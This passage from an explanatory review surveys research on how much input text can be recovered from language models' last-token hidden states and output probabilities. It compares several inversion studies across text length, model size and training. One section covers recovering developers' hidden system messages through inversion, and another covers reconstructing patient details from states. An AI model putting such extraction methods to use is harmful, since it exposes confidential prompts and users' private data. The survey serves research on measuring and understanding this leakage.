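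The choice of method made more of a difference. Zhao and colleagues adapted Vec2Text, an earlier method for recovering text from sentence embeddings, to Mistral's last-token states. On 32-token Wikipedia passages, the adapted version reached a token overlap of 0.31, against 0.42 for Rep2Text. Doubling the training data from 320,000 to 640,000 passages also raised the overlap on 16-token passages from 0.477 to 0.505. The gains were shrinking but had not stopped, so "roughly half" is how much this decoder could recover after that amount of training, and more may well be recoverable from the state.

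## How recovery changes with input length and kind of text

A decoder recovers a much smaller share of a long text than of a short one. Badger measured the decline on three published models: Llama 3 (1 billion parameters), Qwen 3 (0.6 billion), and BERT large, an older Google model. The texts were web pages from FineWeb and, for BERT only, mathematical web pages from its FineMath subset. The table gives the share of tokens that the decoder put in the right place, with the entropy ratio in brackets.

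| Model and text | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (1B), web pages | 34.8% (0.665) | 11.2% (0.490) | 6.0% (0.434) | 5.3% (0.419) |
| Qwen 3 (0.6B), web pages | 35.7% (0.614) | 12.7% (0.459) | 6.6% (0.414) | 5.6% (0.402) |
| BERT large, web pages | 40.2% (0.719) | 11.6% (0.481) | 6.6% (0.406) | 6.0% (0.376) |
| BERT large, mathematics | 72.3% (0.891) | 26.8% (0.641) | 12.6% (0.528) | 9.6% (0.491) |

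Badger's comparison between web pages and mathematics used BERT, which is not a causal model. BERT was trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, so its state at any position can depend on the whole input. Causal models might not show the same difference between the two kinds of text.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar decline in causal models with Rep2Text, which writes the passage word by word. They trained a new adapter for each length of Wikipedia passage. They used Llama-3.1-8B as both target and decoder for passages of up to 64 tokens, and Llama-3.2-3B as both for longer ones. The two models scored within 0.02 of each other at 16 tokens, the only length they tried with both.

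| Passage length | Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 tokens | 8B | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| 16 tokens | 8B | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| 32 tokens | 8B | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 64 tokens | 8B | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 128 tokens | 3B | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 256 tokens | 3B | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

The two studies' results are much closer at equal input lengths than their main results of "one token in twenty" and "roughly half" suggest. For 16-token texts, Badger's decoder placed 35% of the tokens correctly with Llama, while Rep2Text reached a ROUGE-L of 0.47. The choice of layer may explain much of the remaining gap, since Badger used the last layer and Rep2Text used layer 10. With layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, Rep2Text's ROUGE-L fell to 0.37.

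ROUGE-1 is 0.30 at both 128 and 256 tokens, but this doesn't show that the state retains the same share of the text at both lengths. Two unrelated 256-token passages share many more words like "the" and "of" than two 8-token passages do, and these chance matches raise the score for long passages. ROUGE-2, which chance matches affect less, fell from 0.42 to 0.07. Zhao and colleagues ran their control with unrelated passages only at 16 tokens, so it is unclear how much of the 0.30 comes from the state.

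### A handful of tokens at every length

The percentage of tokens recovered can fall as texts get longer even if the number recovered stays the same. If a decoder could always recover five tokens from a state, it would recover 31% of a 16-token text but only 1% of a 512-token text. Guessing would add a few percent in both cases.

Badger's tests of small models suggest how much guessing adds to accuracy. Decoders for two untrained models, a transformer and a masked mixer, both placed exactly 4.67% of the tokens correctly despite having different losses, probably because both wrote the most common token at every position. Badger doesn't make this calculation, but subtracting 4.67% from a decoder's accuracy and multiplying by the input length gives a rough estimate of how many tokens it recovered by using the hidden state. For Llama at 16 tokens, the estimate is (34.8% − 4.67%) × 16, or about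 4.8 tokens.

| Model, web pages | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (1B) | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 (0.6B) | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| BERT large | 5.7 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 6.6 |

The decoder recovers roughly 3 to 7 tokens whether the text has 16 tokens or 512, but the estimates for long texts depend heavily on the floor. At 512 tokens, Llama's figure would be 6.7 tokens with a floor of 4% and zero with a floor of 5.3%. At 16 tokens, it stays between 4.7 and 4.9 over the same range of floors.

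The correct floor for these models is unknown, because Badger measured 4.67% with a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens and these models have vocabularies several times larger. A larger vocabulary splits a text into fewer tokens, but each "the" still takes one, so "the" makes up a larger share of the tokens. Llama's floor is probably above 4.67%, so its decoder may have recovered fewer than three tokens from the state at 512 tokens.

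The losses offer a check that doesn't need a floor from another tokenizer. At 512 tokens, the state contributes very little per token, so the loss is close to what the decoder would reach by guessing. If Badger normalised by Llama's own vocabulary, the loss at 16 tokens was 2.9 nats per token lower than at 512, or about 67 bits for the whole text. The same calculation gives about 77 bits at 64 tokens and 65 bits at 256, so these totals are also nearly constant. An arbitrary Llama token takes about 17 bits to specify, so 67 bits would be enough for about four tokens. These estimates may be too high, since a decoder that predicts all positions at once can count the same information twice.

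### Long texts gave the decoder fewer states to learn from

Badger kept the total number of training tokens the same for every text length. Each step used 32,768 tokens, enough for 2,048 texts of 16 tokens but only 64 texts of 512 tokens. Each text gives one state, so the decoder for the longest texts was trained on one thirty-second as many states as the decoder for the shortest. Some of the decline could therefore come from too little training.

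When Zhao and colleagues increased the training set for 16-token passages from 10,000 to 640,000 states, the BERTScore rose from 0.64 to 0.80. This is a large gain, given that unrelated passages already score about 0.40.

Still, it is unlikely to explain the whole decline. Badger found that the losses of the decoders for small models levelled off during training, so more of the same training would have helped little. Zhao and colleagues used 640,000 passages as their default at every length, and scores still fell with length. But using the same number of passages may put decoders for long passages at a disadvantage, because they have more positions to learn and so may need more states to be trained equally well.

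### Predictable text is easier to recover

Badger presents the hypothesis that less varied text is easier to invert, and the results for BERT fit it. BERT's decoder placed 1.6 to 2.3 times as many tokens correctly on mathematical pages as on general web pages. However, a decoder also guesses predictable text better without information from the hidden state.

The entropy ratio gives a rough way to separate how easy the text is to guess from how much the hidden state helps. At 512 tokens, where the decoder mostly has to guess, the ratio was 0.491 for mathematics and 0.376 for web pages, so the mathematical text was easier to guess. Shortening the texts to 16 tokens raised the ratio by 0.400 for mathematics and 0.343 for web pages. These gains are directly comparable because BERT's vocabulary is the same for both. They suggest that the state helped only about 17% more on mathematics, although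 its share of correct tokens at 16 tokens was 80% higher.

Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) found that mathematics was the kind of text recovered least accurately from Mamba, a causal model that uses a fixed-size state instead of attention. In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, they trained decoders, themselves Mamba models, to reconstruct texts of 4 to 256 tokens starting from this state. In the smallest model, which has 130 million parameters, the state has about 590,000 numbers across all layers, more than a hundred times as many as a typical transformer's last-token state.

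The much larger state allows much better recovery, but scores still fall as texts get longer. On a scale from 0 to 100, the smallest model's ROUGE score was 98.6 for 4-token texts, 85.0 for 128 tokens and 66.6 for 256. The kind of text made almost no difference at 4 tokens, but at 256 tokens the score was 69.7 for web text and 41.6 for a collection called DM Mathematics. The other seven kinds of text, which included computer code and legal documents, had scores similar to one another.

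The two studies use very different mathematical texts. DM Mathematics consists of automatically generated exercises full of arbitrary numbers and letters, while FineMath consists of web pages that often explain mathematics in standard phrases. Badger also trained a decoder specifically on FineMath, whereas Hossain and colleagues trained theirs on a broad mixture of texts. Both results are therefore consistent with predictable text being easier to recover.

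Hossain and colleagues tested this idea more directly by comparing errors with perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a model finds a text. The decoder left out more tokens from texts with higher perplexity. The score fell to 0.5 in the extreme case of 256 tokens of random numbers. At 256 tokens, tweets in African American Vernacular English scored 59.7, while versions of the same tweets in Standard American English scored 65.3. At 4 tokens, the scores were almost identical.

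It is hard to tell whether unpredictable text is missing from the state or only harder to decode. A word-by-word decoder's knowledge of language doesn't help it recover random numbers and may even cause errors. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that some of the omissions may be the decoder's errors, but argue that these errors are too small to overturn their main findings, because their method reproduces earlier results about how Mamba's memory declines with length. That supports the overall trend with length, but the decoder could still be worse at some kinds of text than others.

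Zhao and colleagues' test on unfamiliar text shows that recovery can depend heavily on the decoder. They applied decoders trained on 32-token Wikipedia passages to one-sentence summaries of patients' medical notes. For Mistral 7B's states, Rep2Text's ROUGE-1 fell only from 0.41 to 0.37, while the adapted Vec2Text's fell from 0.38 to 0.14. Both methods used the same model's last-token states, so Vec2Text's failure on the medical summaries came mostly from its decoder, not from a lack of information in the states.

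### Recovering prompts from next-token probabilities

An earlier result looks much better than any of these results for transformers. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) recovered 27% of prompts exactly from Llama 2 7B, with an average token overlap (F1) of 78 out of 100. They used only the probabilities that the model assigned to each possible next token after the prompt, not the hidden state.

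Their method takes the logarithms of these 32,000 probabilities and splits them into 42 pieces. A small network turns each piece into a vector, and T5, a pretrained language model with 222 million parameters, takes the 42 vectors as input and generates the prompt. They trained it on about 2.3 million instructions of the kind people give to chatbots.

The model computes these probabilities from the last layer's last-token state, so whatever they reveal about the prompt must have been in that state. The reverse is also true under mild conditions, as Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) show in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*. Token i gets the score wᵢ · h, where h is the state and wᵢ is that token's row in the unembedding matrix. Softmax exponentiates all the scores and divides them by the same sum. This sum cancels when one log-probability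 is subtracted from another:

log pᵢ − log pⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h

Each difference is a linear equation in the entries of h. Llama 2 7B's states have 4,096 entries, so 4,096 independent equations determine the state. The full list of probabilities supplies 31,999. Without the model's weights, an attacker can't solve for h but can obtain it up to an unknown linear transformation, which is enough for a trained decoder's input. In practice, Nazir and colleagues use 100 more tokens than the state has entries, because some rows of the matrix are nearly dependent on one another.

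Their experiments confirm the equivalence. A decoder that used these compressed values recovered 27.0% of the instructions to Llama 2 exactly, close to the 26.6% that Morris and colleagues recovered from all 32,000 probabilities. Morris and colleagues were in effect decoding a single last-token state, as Badger later did.

### Why those prompts were easier to recover

Badger offers the prompts' length and lack of variety as explanations for the difference. The prompts in Morris and colleagues' experiments had at most 64 tokens, and most came from a collection whose prompts average about 21 words. Badger's main experiments used 512-token inputs, so length accounts for much of the gap.

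Input length can't account for all of the difference in recovery. Rep2Text's ROUGE-1, a score comparable to token overlap, was only 0.40 on Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens. Chatbot instructions are probably easier because they use many stock phrases and formats, such as "Write an essay about" or a list of answer options at the end. Morris and colleagues also trained T5 to guess the prompt from the text of the chat model's reply. It never recovered a prompt exactly, but its token overlap was 65, compared with 76 using the probabilities. Much of the overlap therefore requires only a rough idea of the topic and familiarity with how people phrase instructions. Exact recovery is better evidence that the state contains details of the wording.

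A decoder's familiarity with the kind of text can matter more than the text's length. Morris and colleagues also tested their decoder on conversational prompts that Anthropic had collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. These prompts average only 18 tokens, but exact recovery from Llama 2 dropped to 6%. The reconstructions were too long, averaging about 40 tokens. On requests for computer code, the decoder recovered 10.5% exactly.

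The amount of training data also affects recovery. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) used the same method as a baseline in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, but with only 15,000 training prompts from each of eight instruction collections, all of which Morris and colleagues had also used. For Llama 2's chat version, average token overlap was 52, and exact recovery was 0.05%, compared with 23% in the original study. Ye and colleagues did not limit prompts to 64 tokens, so length may explain part of the drop. But the model was the same and the instructions were of the same kind, so a decoder with too little training can evidently make a state seem to retain much less of its input than it does.

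In a smaller experiment with GPT-2 and prompts of up to 16 tokens, Morris and colleagues raised token overlap from 60 to 68 by increasing the decoder from 60 million to 738 million parameters, so their method had not reached its limit either.

They also looked for traces of individual words over longer distances. They replaced one word near the start of each of 100 Wikipedia paragraphs with a synonym and compared Llama 2's next-token probabilities at later positions. The differences faded for likely tokens, but the 16-bit probabilities still differed in some bits, mostly for unlikely tokens. Like the fading that Xiang measured, this trace doesn't show that a decoder could recover the word.

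### Several generation steps reveal more

Nazir and colleagues improved recovery by letting the model write part of its reply and using the probabilities at every step. The next table shows the share of prompts they recovered exactly from the chat version of Llama 2. They trained the decoder only on instructions, so the other two columns show its results on unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

| Steps in training | Steps in the test | Instructions | Code requests | Anthropic's conversational prompts |
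|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 24.3% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 16 | 16 | 40.5% | 23.4% | 6.6% |
| 16 | 32 | 45.4% | 56.7% | 9.9% |
| 32 | 64 | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

With 32 steps, the decoder has 32 states to work with, because each generated token adds a new last-token state. Each new state can draw on details of the prompt that the earlier ones lacked, so these gains don't mean that one state contains more than the earlier experiments suggested.

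The reply also tends to paraphrase the prompt. In one example, the decoder could recover the word "afraid" only after the model had written "fear". This probably explains why more steps helped so much with code requests, since the reply often begins by restating the request. Even a method that used only the generated text recovered 21% of the instructions exactly, close to the 24% from one full set of probabilities.

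Nazir and colleagues had much less success recovering system messages, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a chatbot before the user writes anything. Even with 64 steps, token overlap was only 38 and 34 on two collections, compared with 89 for ordinary instructions. They suggest that the chat model's training makes it less likely to reveal such messages. But system messages also tend to be longer, and they differ from the prompts the decoder had trained on. When they trained the decoder further on just 50 examples from each collection, the overlap rose to 51 and 44. This left the chat model unchanged, so part of the difficulty must have been the decoder's unfamiliarity with this kind of text.

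## Whether larger models and more training retain more

In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger writes that hidden states hold relatively little input information "regardless of data and compute scale during training". If so, the last-token state won't retain more of the text as models improve. Badger supports the claim by comparing models before and after training, and small models with published ones up to 14 times their size.

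### Before and after training

Badger trained decoders on the last-token states of small causal models and of models with random weights. All the models processed 512-token web texts using the same 8,000-token vocabulary, so the losses are directly comparable.

| Model | Loss, untrained | Loss, trained | Entropy ratio, untrained | Entropy ratio, trained | Token accuracy, untrained | Token accuracy, trained |
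|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 6.643 | 6.214 | 0.264 | 0.310 | 4.67% | 5.01% |
| Masked mixer | 5.937 | 5.815 | 0.343 | 0.356 | 4.67% | 5.48% |

Badger concludes that next-token training adds little. For the transformer, the entropy ratio understates the change because it includes what a decoder could guess without the state. Such guessing has an estimated loss of 6.76 nats per token. The untrained transformer's state lowers this loss by 0.12 nats and the trained one's by 0.55, so by this estimate training more than quadrupled the usable information. That factor depends heavily on the 6.76 estimate, but the difference of 0.43 nats between the two models does not. For the masked mixer, the same calculation gives an increase of only about 15%.

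Over 512 tokens, 0.43 nats per token is about 317 bits, enough to specify 24 arbitrary tokens from this vocabulary. Yet the decoder placed only about two more tokens correctly. Part of the gap may come from counting the same information at several positions. The rest probably comes from information about the text as a whole. For example, a state that encodes chemistry as the topic makes "acid" more likely at every position, but rarely likely enough to be the decoder's first choice.

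Architecture made a bigger difference than training. The decoder had a lower loss with an untrained masked mixer than with a trained transformer. However, the mixer's state has 1,024 numbers and the transformer's only 512. Some of the gap may also come from the decoders, because Badger usually gives the decoder the same architecture as the model it decodes.

Badger trained new token embeddings along with the decoder, which also helped the untrained models somewhat by giving even a random network the text in a form suited to it. This probably makes the effect of training look smaller than it is.

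Xiang's and von Strauss's measures of distance don't show the same improvement with training, but two states can move closer together and still become easier to decode.

In Badger's earlier gradient searches on the states at every position, training made transformers somewhat easier to invert and some masked mixers harder. Training on ten times as many stories narrowed the gap between the two architectures further. Badger suggests that next-token prediction may favour an intermediate level of retention, but training may equally have changed how easy the models are to search.

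Training can also affect one kind of information much more than another. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) tested how well linear classifiers could read two kinds of information about geometric constraints from the hidden states of eight models. On a scale from 0 to 1, pretraining raised the score for one kind by 0.17 to 0.22, but for the other by only 0.04 to 0.05, because randomly initialized networks already scored nearly 0.7 on it. A nonlinear classifier given the raw input read the first kind about as well as the linear classifier did from the trained states, so pretraining made this information easier to read but need not have added any.

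### Models with a fixed-size memory

Unlike a transformer, a recurrent model can't access earlier tokens directly, so it can't recover information that its fixed-size memory loses. Badger therefore argues in *Structured Recurrent Mixers for Massively Parallelized Sequence Generation* that retention matters more for recurrent models than for transformers, and measures it in two recurrent models.

The structured recurrent mixer is a masked mixer whose mixing weights have to follow a simple pattern. An ordinary masked mixer needs all the earlier vectors to apply its weights. In one version of the restricted pattern, each token has one weight, which shrinks by a constant factor with every further step. The model can then replace the earlier vectors with a running sum:

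Sₙ = λSₙ₋₁ + αₙxₙ

Here xₙ is the new token's vector, αₙ is its weight and λ is a learned number between 0.9 and 1. A token 500 positions back keeps 0.7% of its original weight if λ is 0.99, and almost none if λ is 0.9. Badger chose this design after finding, among other patterns, that many weights in trained masked mixers decline with distance.

Mamba also updates a fixed-size state at each token, but how much it keeps and adds depends on the token. For example, it can learn to store a name and ignore a comma.

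Training lowered the structured recurrent mixer's entropy ratio slightly, from 0.324 to 0.317, and raised Mamba's from 0.193 to 0.220. Badger gives one figure for each model and no error bars, so the small drop may be due to chance. Mamba's rise isn't convincing either, because both of its ratios are below the 0.25 or so that a decoder could reach without the state.

More seriously, the test doesn't examine the memory these models depend on. The decoder received the last layer's output at the final token, which is 512 numbers. The structured recurrent mixer keeps a running sum of that size in each of its 16 layers, or 8,192 numbers in total, and uses all of them to process the next token. Hossain and colleagues decoded Mamba's complete recurrent state and recovered most of the text at 128 tokens. They used a larger model and a different decoder, but their result suggests that a low score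 for the output vector is weak evidence of what the memory holds.

Transformers did have a clear advantage in one of Badger's tests of finding information in the input. On SWDE, where models extract facts from web pages, a transformer scored 21.1, a structured recurrent mixer 3.5 and a Mamba model 2.3, all with the same training compute. On SQuAD 2, a set of reading questions, the structured recurrent mixer did best. These scores also depend on how well each model interprets the question, so they are only indirect evidence about memory.

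### A thousand times more compute

Badger compared the small transformer with two larger models, Qwen 3 with 0.6 billion parameters and a Llama 3 model with one billion. They have about 9 and 14 times as many parameters and took more than a thousand times as much compute to train. Badger calls the increase in entropy ratio modest. At 512 tokens, the ratios were 0.402 and 0.419, compared with 0.31 for the small transformer.

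The change of vocabulary could account for the whole increase, although Badger presents the ratio as independent of vocabulary size. The fifth column of the table gives the loss that corresponds to each ratio, assuming Badger normalised by the model's own vocabulary. The sixth column gives the ratio that the small transformer's loss of 6.214 nats would correspond to with that vocabulary.

| Model | Parameters | Vocabulary | Entropy ratio | Implied loss (nats) | Ratio for a loss of 6.214 | Token accuracy |
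|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | about 70 million | 8,000 | 0.31 | 6.2 | 0.31 | 5.0% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.6 billion | 151,669 | 0.402 | 7.1 | 0.48 | 5.6% |
| Llama 3 | 1 billion | 128,256 | 0.419 | 6.8 | 0.47 | 5.3% |

Both larger models score below the ratio in the sixth column. That doesn't mean they retain less, because losses aren't comparable between vocabularies, and Badger didn't measure how well a decoder does without the state for either model. If the frequency entropy of Llama's tokens were between 7.3 and 7.6 nats, a decoder with no state would already have a ratio of 0.35 to 0.38. That would be 0.10 to 0.13 higher than the small transformer's no-state ratio of about 0.25, while the measured ratio rose by 0.11 between the two models.

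Token accuracy gives no better evidence of an effect of scale. The larger models score only 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points above the small transformer, or between one and three more tokens in 512. The small masked mixer scored 5.48%, which is higher than Llama. Accuracy also ranks Qwen above Llama, the reverse of their order by entropy ratio.

Some features of the experiment put the larger models at a disadvantage. Badger left the larger models' original token embeddings frozen, although control experiments had shown that replacing the embeddings improves recovery. Their tokens are also longer, so a 512-token input contains more text. Badger decoded only the last layer, but a decoder often recovers more from an earlier one.

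So Badger's result supports a narrower claim than the one in the abstract. This decoder recovers only a few tokens of a 512-token text from the last-token states of models with about 70 million to one billion parameters. The experiment is too coarse to show whether that amount doubles or stays the same over that range, and it provides no evidence about models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters.

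### Size and model family in Rep2Text

Zhao and colleagues tested larger models on much shorter texts. They used Llama-3.1-8B to decode the last-token states of four models that had processed 16-token Wikipedia passages, and trained a separate adapter for each layer they examined. The scores below are ROUGE-1, which measures single-word overlap.

| Target model | Numbers in the state | Layer 10 | Best layer | Last layer tested |
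|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3,072 | 0.51 | 0.64 (layer 26 of 28) | 0.64 |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 0.52 | 0.55 (layer 15 of 32) | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 0.48 | 0.48 (layer 10 of 32) | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3,072 | 0.45 | 0.46 (layer 9 of 28) | 0.38 |

The two Llama models are the only pair from one family. The larger one has more than twice as many parameters, but its best score is only 0.02 higher, which could be noise. Gemma's scores at layers 9, 10 and 13 were 0.53, 0.51 and 0.53, and the 0.02 dip at layer 10 probably comes more from a separate training run than from anything in the model.

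The gap between families is much larger. Gemma-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are of similar size, but their best scores differ by 0.16. The width of the state doesn't explain this, since Gemma's is narrower than Llama-3.1-8B's and as wide as the smaller Llama's. Almost all of Gemma's lead comes from its late layers. At layer 10, all four models score between 0.45 and 0.52. After that, recovery from the Llama models declines towards the output, while recovery from Gemma rises steeply in the last few layers. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the best layer depends on the architecture, but they don't identify which feature of Gemma is responsible.

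The tokenizer may again partly explain Mistral's smaller lead over Llama. Mistral's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, a quarter as many as Llama's, so 16 of its tokens usually cover less text. If Zhao and colleagues cut each passage to 16 of the target model's own tokens, Mistral's passages were a little shorter and therefore easier. This can't explain Gemma's lead, because Gemma's vocabulary is about twice the size of Llama's.

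Gemma's lead also disappears on measures of meaning. Its best layer scored 0.64 for preserving names and other entities and 0.86 for preserving topic, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.74 and 0.91. A ranking of models by how much they retain would therefore depend on whether it was based on wording or meaning.

These results suggest that family affects retention more than size does among models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. But families differ in training data, architecture, vocabulary and training method, and four models are too few to separate these effects. A cleaner test of size would compare models of different sizes that share all of these, and would search each for its best layer, because the choice of layer can change the result. Decoding only the last layers, as in Badger's comparison, would make Gemma seem to retain far more than Llama, while decoding only layer 10 would show hardly any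 difference.

### Why larger decoders did not help

The full scores of the five decoders that Zhao and colleagues tried on Mistral's layer-10 states show no steady gain from size:

| Decoder | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Entity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.74 |

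They conclude that the decoder's family matters more than its scale. The two Llama decoders did equally well on word overlap, and the smallest model in the table scored higher than a Qwen model ten times its size. The decoder also didn't have to be the same model that produced the states. Llama-3.2-3B's states gave a score of 0.46 when the same model decoded them and 0.45 when Llama-3.1-8B did.

The family effect is less certain because the training settings differed. The Qwen adapters were trained for five passes over the data instead of three, and the one for the 32-billion-parameter model used about twice the batch size and a higher learning rate. Within the Qwen family, the largest decoder did best, so size may still have a modest benefit.

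Another reason size would matter little here is that only the adapter was trained. A larger decoding model had learned more about language, but it couldn't learn to decode another model's states. Morris and colleagues trained the whole decoder and did recover more with a larger one.

### Checkpoints from the middle of training

Comparing an untrained network with a fully trained one can miss a rise and fall during training. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) used published checkpoints to follow the open OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters throughout training.

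Their measure uses entropy instead of a decoder. They scale each hidden state to length one, compare it with 100 random directions, and convert the similarities into weights that sum to one. They average the weights over all states in a layer and compute the entropy of the result, which measures how widely the states are spread. Then they repeat the calculation for states that belong to the same token. The more the entropy drops, the more information the states contain about that token. They also repeat it for states that share the same last two, three or four tokens, and average all the results over layers.

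In the 7-billion-parameter model, the states first gained information about the text that follows. Later, as the prediction loss levelled off, they lost information about the input. The 32-billion-parameter model followed a similar course. The smallest model completed the first phase but then fluctuated without compressing its input effectively. Its states also represented the current token more, and the context less, than those of the larger models did. Across 47 published models, those that kept less information about individual tokens tended to do better on benchmarks, though the correlation was weak (−0.38).

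This seems to suggest that larger and better-trained models discard more, the opposite of what was expected. But the measure can't show how much of a text someone could recover. With 100 directions, it can't register more than log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, per state in any layer, while specifying a single arbitrary Llama 3 token takes about 17 bits. It also goes back no further than four tokens, because longer sequences repeat too rarely to give reliable estimates. And a state that replaces some detail about its own token with information about the context might make the rest of the text easier to recover.

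The amount of training data also affects the pattern. The 6.9-billion-parameter model in Pythia, an older open family, was still in the expanding phase late in training. Conklin and colleagues think it was undertrained, as it was trained on less than a tenth as many tokens as the smallest OLMo 2 model. Models compared by size alone could therefore be at different stages of the same process.

### Instruction tuning

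Most people use models that have been trained further to follow instructions. Conklin and colleagues found that in the Llama and Gemma families, this training barely changed how much information the hidden states held about the input tokens, though it often added information about which answers people prefer.

Prompt-recovery experiments suggest a small drop in recovery from a base model to its chat version. Morris and colleagues decoded what amounts to one last-token state and recovered 27% of instructions exactly from Llama 2 7B and 23% from its chat version. Both models are the same size, so the difference must come from the chat training, the prompt format or the decoders.

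Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, found a much larger effect in the opposite direction when they reconstructed prompts from a model's reply. They trained a second model to predict text backwards, so that it could generate the prompt from the reply. It recovered 35% of prompts exactly from the replies of the base version of Qwen 3 with 0.6 billion parameters, and 65% from those of the chat version. A chat model tends to answer the question and repeat its wording, whereas a base model may continue the text. Because a reply draws on many hidden states, chat training can make a prompt much easier to infer without making any one state hold more of it.

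## Which content survives in one hidden state

Rep2Text recovers roughly half the words of a 16-token passage from one last-token state, but a reader may care more about which names the recovered text contains than how many words match. The table gives GPT-4.1-mini's ratings for sentence structure, named entities (such as people, places and organisations) and topic, from Zhao and colleagues' experiments, alongside ROUGE-L scores for exact wording. All scores run from 0 to 1.

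| Passage length | Llama model | Wording (ROUGE-L) | Structure | Entities | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 tokens | 8B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| 16 tokens | 8B | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 32 tokens | 8B | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| 64 tokens | 8B | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 16 tokens | 3B | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 128 tokens | 3B | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| 256 tokens | 3B | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.68 |

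As passages lengthen from 16 to 256 tokens, the smaller model's scores drop by 56% for wording, 44% for structure, 43% for entities and 23% for topic. The scores use different scales, so these percentages are only roughly comparable. But their order makes sense if a state supplies about the same amount of information at every length, as Badger's losses suggest. Identifying the topic takes about as many bits for a long passage as for a short one, whereas each extra token adds wording.

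### One recovered passage

One of the paper's 32-token examples is the opening of the Wikipedia article on William Robertson Nicoll, a Scottish clergyman and journalist.

| Detail | Original | Reconstruction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Title, name, dates, description | The same | Right |
| Church | "Scottish Free Church" | "Free", where the text breaks off | Right as far as it goes |
| Birth | 10 October 1851 | 1 May 1845 | Six years off |
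| Death | 4 May 1923 | 6 March 1914 | Nine years off |
| Occupation | Not yet mentioned | "minister" | True, but not in the original |
| Name | William Robertson Nicoll | John Duncan | Invented |
| Other name | None | "J. Duncan" | Invented |
| Title and honours | Sir, CH, LLD | None | Missing |

The reconstruction describes a different churchman of about the same generation. Its ROUGE-1 is only 0.21, but GPT-4.1-mini scored it 0.8 each for structure, entities and topic.

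"Minister" was a correct guess, and longer reconstructions contain other correct guesses. When reconstructing the opening of an article on the film *Rush Hour 2*, the decoder correctly added that the first film came out in 1998, which the original passage doesn't mention. Either the decoding model or the target model must have learned the year in training, so even a correct detail doesn't necessarily come from the input.

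### High marks for the wrong names

The entity score can be high even when the decoder recovers the wrong names. The instructions tell the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, to give full marks only to reconstructions that contain all the key entities of the original. But it gave full marks to "Metro Boomin production discography" when the original was about Tyler, the Creator, another music producer, and to a list of four Singaporean actors that had only one name in common with the original list. An entity score of 0.74 therefore doesn't mean that the decoder recovered 74% of the names, because often it recovered only the right kind of name.

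The check with five volunteers doesn't rule out this problem. Zhao and colleagues compared only the average ratings, which were fairly close, and averages can match even when the judge and the volunteers disagree about many individual passages. The check supports using the scores to compare lengths or layers, but not reading them as shares of the content.

### Patient summaries

Word overlap fell only a little when Zhao and colleagues applied the decoder trained on Wikipedia to one-sentence summaries of medical notes. For Mistral 7B's states, the structure score rose from 0.57 to 0.59. The structure was probably easy to guess, because a language model had written all the summaries to the same instructions. The topic score fell from 0.86 to 0.64, and the entity score from 0.66 to 0.48. The true loss of entities is probably larger, because the medical scoring rules are looser. For example,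 they count an age within five years as a close match and accept a symptom of the same category. The decoder also made up specific values, including an implausible body mass index.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same group, measured such details one by one, using the last-token states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 250 patient summaries and 250 harmful requests. It compared several trained methods for reading a state, and also measured how well a model could answer the same questions with no text and with the original text. The last column below shows how much of the gap between these two scores the best method closed.

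| Content | No text | Best method | Original text | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's sex | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Category of harmful request | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 88% |
| Intent of harmful request | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 76% |
| Main complaint | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 47% |
| Age, within two years | 0.20 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 36% |
| Key medical finding | 0.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 12% |
| Patient's name | 0.00 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 9% |

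The methods recovered coarse facts much better than specific ones. The three that answer questions directly from the state also produced made-up names for 87% to 99% of the patients. The group's new method, AVPO, first reconstructs the text, and a separate model then answers from the reconstruction. It produced made-up names for at most 10% of the patients and correct names for at most 3%. It mostly left names out, which is less misleading but doesn't recover any more of the input.

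The best method differs from row to row, and none does well on every row. The final version of AVPO got the patient's sex right 70% of the time, no better than without any text, while an earlier version got it right 96% of the time from the same hidden states.

### Whether typical text can pass for the gist

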